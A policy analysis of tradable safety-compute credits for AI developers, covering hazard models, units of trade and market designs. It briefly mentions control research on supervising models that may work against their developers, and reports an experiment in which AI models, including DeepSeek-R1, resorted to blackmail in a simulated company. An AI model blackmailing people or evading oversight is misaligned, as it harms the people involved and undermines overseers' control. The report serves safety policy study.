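The model follows the developer for 18 months, during which AI goes from automating the engineering work at an AI company to surpassing human scientists in every field. At any point the developer might permanently lose control of its AI, which Gan calls a catastrophe.

As a formula, Gan's assumption about how fast safety researchers learn is:

y = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s ÷ 5)

Here s is the safety share in per cent, and y is the speed of learning relative to the speed at a share of 5 per cent. The first 0.5 represents learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what a developer finds out by studying models already in use. At a share of 14.8 per cent, y is about 1.36, so nearly tripling the safety share speeds up learning by about 36 per cent.

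Safety knowledge then lowers the hazard, which is the chance of a catastrophe in a given month if none has happened yet:

hazard = hazard without safety knowledge × e^(−S)

The stock of knowledge, S, grows by 0.086 × y each month. A year of research at a 5 per cent share cuts the hazard from a given model to about 36 per cent of what it would otherwise be, and a year at 14.8 per cent cuts it to about 25 per cent.

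Gan chose the 0.086, rather than measuring it, so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. Both percentages come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, but the group's 40 per cent was for a cap on risk, and Gan applied it to a pause. In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how productive safety research is in units of hazard.

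### When the research happens and what it displaces

In the main scenario, the developer keeps half its compute on capability research, cuts the customer share from 45 to 35.2 per cent, and raises the safety share from 5 to 14.8 per cent, where it stays. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 per cent. If the starting probability is 25 per cent, it falls to 16.3 per cent.

These results also assume that the danger ends after 18 months. In one variation, the danger continues at full strength and fades only as safety knowledge grows. The probability of catastrophe is then above 99 per cent, even when 14.5 per cent of compute goes to safety.

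Safety research does more good if it happens early, because the knowledge protects every later model. Gan also tries a plan that puts 25.8 per cent of compute into safety until AI is 30 per cent of the way to the endpoint, which takes about 12 months, and 5 per cent after that. The probability of catastrophe is 52.1 per cent under this plan and 57.7 per cent under the constant share. The early plan also uses about 5 per cent less safety compute in total, given that the developer's compute doubles every six months. A credit earned in the first year would therefore be worth more than one earned in the last six months, even if both stood for the same number of operations.

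The value of a unit also depends on what the chips would have done otherwise. Starting from the 14.8 per cent share, Gan finds that an additional unit of safety compute cuts hazard by 25 per cent more if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers. Slower capability research gives safety researchers more time before each stronger model arrives. (It also means living longer with each model, and this cost outweighs the benefit if safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes.)

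Two sellers could earn the same number of credits but reduce risk by different amounts if one served fewer customers and the other delayed a training run. A regulator could not easily adjust for this, since a developer that uses one pool of chips for both may not know which use it cut.

### Choosing a share without knowing what it buys

Gan also considers a regulator who must fix the shares before learning which of 13 possibilities describes how safety research works. In some, safety research is less productive than expected or its findings don't fully carry over to stronger models. In three, it has spillover, so it also advances capability. Gan measures the effect of not knowing by regret, which is the additional probability of catastrophe compared with the best shares the regulator could have chosen with full knowledge.

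Without spillover, the regret is at most 0.15 percentage points in the main scenario and at most 1.13 points when Gan varies the other assumptions. With spillover, the regret is 4.8 to 5.9 points in the main scenario and 7.2 to 10.7 points across the variations. Gan assumes that each unit of safety compute with spillover advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research does, the same fraction that the AI Futures Project's forecast implies.

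With 14.5 per cent of compute on safety and half on capability research, spillover raises the probability of catastrophe by 0.6 points, from 58.1 to 58.7 per cent. The regret is much larger, at 10 points, because spillover also brings better models to customers sooner, which makes up for some of the compute they lose. A regulator who knew this could have required more safety research for the same loss to customers.

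The small regret without spillover is easy to misread too. It shows that the regulator can choose a sensible share without knowing how productive safety research is. But the safety that the share buys varies enormously:

| Productivity of safety research, compared with Gan's main assumption | Probability of catastrophe at a 5% share | At a 14.5% share | Fall in total hazard over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
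| A quarter | 97.9% | 96.8% | 12% |
| Half | 93.5% | 88.4% | 21% |
| The same | 75.0% | 58.1% | 37% |
| One and a half times | 51.1% | 30.7% | 49% |

The last column uses total hazard H, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), because percentage points understate changes when the probability is close to 100%.

The developer uses the same compute in every row. If each row were a different company, a regulator could sensibly give them all the same safety share, but letting them trade units one for one would be a serious mistake. To allow trading, the regulator would need to know how productive each company's safety research is compared with the others', and nobody has measured that.

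### Two developers with different shares

Suppose two companies of the same size follow Gan's formula, and the buyer devotes 5 per cent of its compute to safety while the seller devotes 20 per cent. Another percentage point of compute would add 0.05 to the buyer's learning but only 0.025 to the seller's, so moving the work to the seller would produce about half as much learning per unit of compute.

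A regulator could correct for this with a conversion factor, much as wetland banks require several restored acres for each one lost:

seller's units per unit the buyer skips = √(seller's share ÷ buyer's share)

In this example, the seller would have to do two units for each one the buyer skipped. But the square root is Gan's assumption about how returns diminish. In one variation, Gan uses a power of 0.2 instead, so returns diminish faster, and the same reasoning gives about three units for each one skipped.

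Company size also matters, because learning in the model depends on the share of compute devoted to safety rather than the amount. Suppose one developer has 1,000 units of compute, another has 100, and both devote 5 per cent to safety. In the model, they learn at the same speed, although one uses 50 units and the other 5. One more unit of safety compute would increase the speed of learning ten times as much at the smaller company.

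That seems too extreme. If learning still followed a square root but depended on the amount of compute, the additional unit would add about three times as much at the smaller company. Gan tests such a version, but only for one developer as its compute grows over time.

The formula also has no minimum scale. A small company might be unable to run a useful experiment that requires training a large model. Below the amount of compute such an experiment needs, returns would increase instead of diminishing, so it would be better for one seller to do the work than for several companies to do a little each.

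### How competitors respond

A developer might respond to a safety requirement by speeding up its capability research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing developers, each of which gains from finishing early but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. In the model, forcing all three to raise safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of their compute lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 per cent. The probability would fall further if the developers did not also raise capability research from 50 to 75 per cent of their compute, leaving none for customers.

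Real companies would probably not go that far, because they need the revenue, which the model leaves out. The AI Futures Project's minimum share for customers would also prevent it. But a partial response seems plausible, so the value of a safety credit depends partly on what else the seller does with its chips.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask how the price of compute affects safety in a race. In their model, each developer buys compute and divides it between making its system perform better and making it safe:

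performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B set how productive the two kinds of research are, and α and β set how quickly returns diminish. Safety is the odds against the developer causing a disaster, so a value of 20 means 20 to 1, or a risk of about 4.8 per cent. If θ is above zero, a system becomes harder to make safe as it performs better.

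Suppose that α is 0.5 and θ is 1, and that two developers use the same amount of safety compute but one's system performs twice as well. If the weaker system's odds of safety are 20 to 1, the stronger system's are 10 to 1, a risk of 9.1 per cent. The stronger system's developer would need four times as much safety compute to reach 20 to 1.

An additional unit of safety compute also lowers risk more at the developer with the stronger system. Ten per cent more would lower that developer's risk by about 0.39 percentage points, compared with 0.21 for the weaker developer. If the stronger developer buys credits from the weaker one, research therefore moves to where it lowers risk less. This could work against the conclusion from Gan's formula, because the developer with the strongest system may also have the most safety compute.

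Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α ÷ β. For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5 and cheaper compute leads every developer to use four times as much for both purposes. The odds against a disaster then double if θ is 0, stay the same if θ is 1 and halve if θ is 2.

Nobody knows which case is realistic. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims by solving the model for many combinations of values, which does not prove them. They also point out that there is much less research on how compute improves safety than on how it improves performance.

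Their results on subsidies are relevant to credits, because selling credits gives one developer money to spend on more compute. A very large subsidy to one developer makes a disaster unlikely, since its competitors can no longer keep up and it can be careful without falling behind. A moderate subsidy can make things worse by pushing competitors to cut corners. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the paper, Jensen writes that changing prices alone doesn't look especially promising, and that a discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably be much better. Payment for safety credits would be closer to that discount, if the credits stood for useful work.

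### Which research needs the strongest models

A study on an online forum tried to find out how much safety research needs a frontier developer's models. Its author collected 521 papers and posts on AI safety from 2019 to 2025, using annual reviews of the field. A language model then scored how far each one's main result depended on advanced AI:

- 1: The result didn't depend on experiments with AI models.
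- 2: Models behind the frontier were enough.
- 3: Stronger models improved the work but weren't necessary.
- 4: The result required a frontier model.

It could score 477 of them. About 64 per cent got a 1 or 2, 33 per cent got a 3, and only 13 papers, or 2.7 per cent, got a 4. The results varied a lot by subfield:

| Subfield | Result |
|---|---|
| Theory | All 43 papers scored 1 or 2 |
| Interpretability | 86.5% of 104 papers scored 1 or 2 |
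| Evaluations and benchmarks | 62.5% scored 3 |
| Control and monitoring | 8.9% scored 4, the highest proportion of any subfield |

Control research develops ways to supervise a model that may be working against its developer. It makes sense that this work depends more on strong models, because a model too weak to evade supervision can't test it properly.

The scores are approximate. The author checked ten by hand and agreed with five. The other five differed by only one level, and none involved a score of 4. The sample also leaves out unpublished work inside AI companies, where frontier models probably matter most. Among the most cited quarter of papers, 7.3 per cent scored 4.

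If the pattern is right, a regulator could allow fairly free trade in interpretability research, including with universities and nonprofits, and limit trade in control research to developers with similar models. But the study measured access to models, not the amount of compute or the value of the findings. A test of a frontier model might need only a few chip-hours, while an interpretability project on an old model might need thousands.

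Findings from weaker models may also not apply to stronger ones. In one of Gan's variations, knowledge gained at the start loses half its protective effect by the end of the 18 months. The same 14.5 per cent safety share then lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 10 percentage points instead of 17.

Experiments show that both the model and the amount of compute can change the result. In 2024 OpenAI researchers trained o1, then a frontier model, to reason about written safety rules before answering. The model behaved more safely when they gave it more compute for reasoning. They didn't establish the main result on any weaker model.

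In a 2025 experiment, researchers tested whether AI models would resort to blackmail in a simulated company. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 79 per cent of the main trials. Llama 4 Maverick also did so after the researchers made a small change to the prompt. That change would have required almost no compute, yet it revealed a danger that many more runs of a poorly chosen prompt might have missed.

### When developers share their findings

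If developers publish their safety research, the compute a seller spends on it can protect the buyer's models too. This is the strongest reason to care less about where the research happens.

Suppose two developers each owe ten experiments, and one pays the other to do all 20. If the seller keeps the results private, its own models get the benefit of 20 experiments and the buyer's get none. If it publishes them and each finding is worth 80 per cent as much to the other company, the position is much better:

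| | Value to the seller | Value to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Private findings, no trade | 10 | 10 |
| Private findings, trade | 20 | 0 |
| Published findings, no trade | 18 | 18 |
| Published findings, trade | 20 | 16 |

If the companies publish their results, trade shifts only a little of the benefit from the buyer to the seller. This assumes that the 20 experiments are all different. Without trade, the two companies might run some of the same ones, a waste that a single seller could avoid. But two independent teams can check each other's results and may try ideas that one team would overlook.

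The shift still matters if a catastrophe at either company would harm everyone. In Gan's formula, each unit of knowledge removes a fixed proportion of the remaining hazard, so the buyer's loss of two units raises the hazard slightly more than the seller's gain of two lowers it. The buyer loses more if findings transfer poorly between companies. If each finding is worth only 30 per cent as much to the other company, trade lowers the research's value to the buyer from 13 to 6.

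Publication could also encourage developers to go faster. Gan's model of competing developers doesn't seem to cover the case where they share safety findings but keep capability findings private, but it does cover a 25 per cent rise in the productivity of safety research, which sharing might achieve. If developers didn't react, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But more productive safety research makes speed less dangerous, so in the model they raise capability research from 50 to 61 per cent of their compute. The probability then falls only to 66 per cent, and a quarter of the benefit is lost.

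When companies share findings, the quality of the research matters more than where it is done, because a good result protects several companies. Better research can also make up for having much less compute. In Gan's formula, doubling the safety share speeds up the part of learning that uses dedicated compute by only about 41 per cent. A developer whose experiments were 50 per cent more informative would therefore learn more than one that ran twice as many ordinary experiments, yet the second developer would earn twice as many credits under any unit based on compute.

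## One safety-compute trade priced in four units

The choice of unit would matter even if every developer's safety research were equally good. In an invented example, two developers, A and B, make a trade. Each runs 100,000 chips all year, or 876 million chip-hours, and owes a tenth of that, 87.6 million of its own chip-hours.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed of a chip (FLOP per second) | 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |
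| Utilisation | 40% | 30% |
| Cost of a chip-hour | $2 | $4 |
| FLOP performed in a chip-hour | 1.44 × 10¹⁸ | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ |

A pays B to do A's share. B still has its own share to do, so whatever it supplies for A comes on top of that.

### What B must supply

If A did the work itself, it would perform 1.26 × 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of $175 million. How much B must do instead depends on the unit:

| Unit | Calculation | B's chip-hours (million) | B's cost ($ million) | FLOP B performs |
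|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hour | 87.6 × 1 | 87.6 | 350 | 2.37 × 10²⁶ |
| FLOP performed | 87.6 × (1 × 0.4) ÷ (2.5 × 0.3) | 46.7 | 187 | 1.26 × 10²⁶ |
| Dollar | 87.6 × 2 ÷ 4 | 43.8 | 175 | 1.18 × 10²⁶ |
| Peak capacity, in A-chip equivalents | 87.6 ÷ 2.5 | 35.0 | 140 | 0.95 × 10²⁶ |

A's duty is the same in every row, but B's work varies by a factor of 2.5. If A has already agreed to pay a fixed sum, B will want the unit to be peak capacity, which requires the least work from it. A will want chip-hours if it hopes to use the findings, and won't much care which unit is used if it only wants to comply.

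FLOP performed and peak capacity produce different figures only because B's chips run at a lower utilisation than A's. If B also reached 40 per cent utilisation, it would owe 35.0 million chip-hours under either unit.

The dollar figure depends partly on B's accounting. A company that owns its chips pays no hourly rent, so it has to spread the purchase price over the years it expects to use them. If B assumed a shorter life and valued an hour at $5 instead of $4, it would owe 35.0 million hours instead of 43.8 million.

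### Which developer would sell

A probably wouldn't agree to this trade under most of these units. It can do the work itself for $175 million, while B's cost is higher under chip-hours and FLOP, the same under dollars, and lower only under peak capacity.

If the unit were chip-hours or FLOP, the companies would instead save money by having A do B's share, which would otherwise cost B $350 million. The table shows which company would sell under each unit, how much the two would save together, and how the trade would change the amount of computation.

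| Unit | Seller | Joint saving ($ million) | Change in computation on the traded share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hour | A | 175 | −47% |
| FLOP performed | A | 22 | None |
| Dollar | Neither | 0 | No trade |
| Peak capacity | B | 35 | −25% |

Each developer would sell under the unit in which its own chips cost less. Chip-hours produce by far the largest saving, but mainly because A's slow chips replace B's fast ones hour for hour. If the companies split the savings evenly, B would gain more as a buyer under chip-hours than as a seller under peak capacity, so a regulator can't rely on the buyer to object to a bad unit.

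If the mandate is set in FLOP, trading saves the companies $22 million without reducing the amount of computation. That is about 4 per cent of the $526 million they would spend if each did its own share. Trading could save more if one company had better experiments ready, but this example leaves that out. If the mandate is set in dollars, trading saves neither company anything, because a dollar of safety compute costs a dollar wherever it is spent.

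FLOP performed is the only one of the four that always preserves the amount of computation, but it is also the hardest to check, because an auditor has to confirm B's 30 per cent utilisation. *MoE-CAP* (2025) gives a formula that works for mixture-of-experts models:

utilisation = tokens processed per second × FLOP per token ÷ peak FLOP per second

The FLOP count per token includes the active experts, the attention layers (which relate tokens to one another) and the router, which chooses the experts. An auditor can calculate this count from the model's configuration without tracing the program as it runs, but a developer may want to keep the configuration secret. The auditor also has to choose how to count the router's operations. *MoRE* (2026) describes two ways to count them when running a model, one of which gives three times as many as the other.

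### The same FLOP on two models

Suppose the regulator chooses FLOP, and B performs the required 1.26 × 10²⁶. B can still choose which model to study. At about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, a figure that *Inference economics of language models* (2025) also uses for mixture-of-experts models, B can process:

tokens = 1.26 × 10²⁶ ÷ (2 × active parameters)

A model with 100 billion active parameters could process 6.3 × 10¹⁴ tokens, and one with 400 billion could process 1.6 × 10¹⁴. Training takes 6 FLOP per active parameter per token rather than 2, so if B trained the models instead, it would process a third as many tokens.

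The compute needed per token also depends on the length of the text. *What Does a Token Cost?* (2026) also counts the work of comparing each token with those before it. If each comparison took a million FLOP (an invented figure), a token with 100,000 others before it would need 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP on the smaller model instead of 2 × 10¹¹, so B could process only 4.2 × 10¹⁴ such tokens.

These token counts don't measure how much safer anyone becomes. If each test uses 20,000 tokens, B could run about 32 billion tests on the smaller model or 8 billion on the larger one. Suppose the larger model has a dangerous behavior that appears once in a billion tests, and the smaller one doesn't have it. B would probably see the behavior about eight times if it tested the larger model, but would never see it in the smaller one, even with four times as many tests.

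For other questions, the smaller model would be the better choice. If B wants to compare ways of training a model to be honest, and the results carry over to larger models, it can compare four times as many methods for the same FLOP. A discovery about either model doesn't make that model safer until somebody uses it to fix something.

Tokens also vary from company to company. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for research into a tax on the tokens AI companies sell, but acknowledge that tokens "are not a standard unit of measurement". The number of tokens in a sentence depends on its language and on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If the regulator paid by the token, B could earn more by testing its model in a language that its tokenizer splits into smaller pieces.

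Irwin and colleagues also object to taxing FLOP. They imagine a company that halves the FLOP its model needs to write the same 1,000 tokens, which would halve its tax. Under a credit scheme, the same improvement would halve the credits B earned for the same tests, so B would have a reason to leave its test software inefficient.

### Six possible designs

A regulator that can't find a good unit could still reduce the harm from a poor one by changing the design of the market. The table compares six designs on the four tests for a unit: whether developers can count it, whether it converts between chips and models, whether equal amounts produce similar safety, and whether outsiders can check it. The comparisons are this report's own analysis, because published work proposes parts of some designs but doesn't test them on safety credits.

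| Design | Tests it eases | Tests it leaves | Who gains by gaming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion table, revised each year | Conversion | Counting, equal safety, checking | Sellers whose chips or models the table overrates |
| Separate credit classes | Equal safety, partly | Counting, conversion within a class, checking | Sellers that relabel cheap work as a scarcer kind |
| Discount on bought credits | Equal safety, partly | Counting, conversion, checking | Sellers of worthless work, and buyers that disguise purchases |
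| Payment into a common fund | Checking that developers comply; equal safety, if the fund chooses well | Counting and converting what developers owe, checking the funded work | Developers that understate what they owe, and weak applicants |
| Share that can't be traded | Conversion between developers | Counting, equal safety, checking | Developers that relabel their own research |
| Credits for verified results | Conversion; equal safety, if the results are comparable | Counting and checking results | Developers that choose easy results or hide failures |

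### Tables, classes and discounts

A conversion table for A and B would need only one entry. If an hour on B's chips counted as 1.875 hours on A's, which is the ratio of the FLOP they perform per hour, B would supply 46.7 million hours. If the regulator instead assumed that every chip ran at 40 per cent utilisation, the entry would be 2.5, and B could supply 35.0 million hours.

Irwin and colleagues propose something similar for their tax. An independent commission would keep a regularly updated database of "norm" rates for each category of model, based on average use, and tax officials would use these rates when they couldn't verify a company's own count. Bornstein and Bedi also expect the efficiency benchmark in their permit scheme to tighten each year as companies improve.

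Credit sellers could use some of the tricks that Irwin and colleagues expect from tax evaders, but in reverse. A company can often split the same text into tokens in several valid ways, so a seller would report the longest. It could also secretly run a cheaper model than the one it names. If the table gave credits per token in proportion to active parameters, B could report tests on the 400-billion-parameter model while running the 100-billion one, and earn four times as many credits as it should. Irwin and colleagues consider checking token counts from outside and setting norm rates both unsolved problems, so for now auditors would need access to the companies' systems.

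Revising the table creates an incentive to run experiments early. If the regulator announced that B's entry would fall from 2.5 to 1.875 in January, B would earn a third more credits per hour before the change than after it, so it might bring forward experiments that weren't ready.

If tests on small and large models earned separate classes of credit, the regulator wouldn't need to say how many small-model tests equal one large-model test. The US renewable fuel standard and England's habitat rules both limit trade between classes. But a class can still contain very different kinds of work. The eight areas in ARI's proposed tax incentive include protecting AI against attacks, which can use a lot of compute, and developing oversight frameworks, which uses hardly any.

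Classes also make each market smaller. Suppose a quarter of A's duty had to be research on controlling frontier models, and B were the only seller. B could charge nearly as much as it would cost A to build its own team. Any seller whose work fell near the boundary between two classes would also try to get it into the higher-priced one.

A discount would make each bought credit count for less than a unit of the buyer's own research. Wetland banks have used such ratios, and Christoph's risk multiplier similarly changes how many permits a developer needs. No published scheme seems to apply a discount to safety credits.

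Discounting bought credits could correct for the peak-capacity unit in the invented trade. If each bought credit counted as three quarters of a unit, B would have to supply 46.7 million chip-hours instead of 35.0 million. Its cost would rise to $187 million, and the trade would no longer save money. This is the right result because the original $35 million saving came entirely from doing less computation.

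However, a flat discount can drive out the better sellers. Suppose A's own research costs $2 million a unit, an honest seller's costs $1.8 million, and a third company can produce worthless credits for $0.2 million each. If a bought credit counts as four fifths of a unit, A will pay at most $1.6 million for it. The honest seller then leaves the market, while the third company still makes a large profit. A could also avoid the discount by renting B's chips, hiring B's researchers as contractors and reporting the work as its own.

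### A common fund or a share without trade

Instead of finding a seller, A could pay into a fund that supports safety research. The economist Charles Jones has suggested taxing AI chips for this purpose, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). Christoph would spend some permit revenue on "safety-relevant public goods", and the AI Futures Project would let companies donate compute to nonprofits.

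In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) give practical reasons for using the tax system. Companies already know how to pay taxes, and governments already know how to audit them. The US Congress can also pass major tax legislation with a simple majority, while other bills often need 60 votes in the Senate. Faivre and Cen also see a tax as a way to pay for oversight, since governments struggle to compete with companies for AI experts.

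A fund still has to decide how much each company owes. If it taxed chips at a flat rate, A and B would pay the same, although B's chips do nearly twice as much computation. What it taxes also changes how companies behave. For data centres, Faivre and Cen suggest that a tax on electricity would encourage companies to use less of it, while a tax on reserved capacity would encourage steadier demand. Companies might also move their computing to places with lower taxes.

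Suppose developers could pay $3 for each chip-hour of safety research they skipped. A would do its own research, because its chip-hours cost only $2. B would pay $263 million instead of doing its research, saving $88 million. If the fund rented chips like A's at $2 an hour, it could replace only 80 per cent of the computation B skipped. The fund would have to charge B $3.75 per chip-hour to replace all of it, and the regulator would need the same conversion rate of 1.875 to calculate that price.

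The fund could at least choose which research to support, rather than accept whatever a seller had already done. But researchers would have a reason to exaggerate what their projects could achieve, and developers might press the fund to support work that helped their products.

If developers can't trade their required shares, the regulator doesn't need an exchange rate between A and B. The AI Futures Project's safety minimum works this way, except for donations. In the invented example, banning trade would cost the companies only the $22 million they could have saved without reducing computation. The loss would be much larger if some developers can do useful safety research at half the cost of others. A regulator might therefore start without trade and allow it only after seeing what the research costs each company.

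A developer could still relabel capability research as safety research, or fill its share with chips nobody else wanted, but it couldn't sell the surplus.

### Paying for results

Finally, a regulator could ignore compute and give credit for results, such as a new safety method that an outside team has reproduced. A developer with well-designed experiments would then earn more credit than one that had used more chips. But someone would have to decide how much credit each result should get, and developers would look for problems that were easy to solve and sounded important.

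Bornstein and Bedi mention a related idea in which a company pays a deposit and gets it back with interest if its model causes no safety issues for a set period. That might work for frequent, visible failures, but the incentive is weak for rare ones. Suppose the deposit is $100 million and a model has a 5 per cent chance of causing a serious incident during the period. Cutting the chance to 1 per cent would save the company only $4 million on average, while hiding an incident would save it the whole deposit.

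Paying for results also changes who bears the risk when research fails. B could use 46.7 million chip-hours, do the research properly and find nothing. If A had paid in advance, it would have no credits and would still owe its share. If A instead bought only verified results, B would bear the loss from failed projects and charge more for successful ones.
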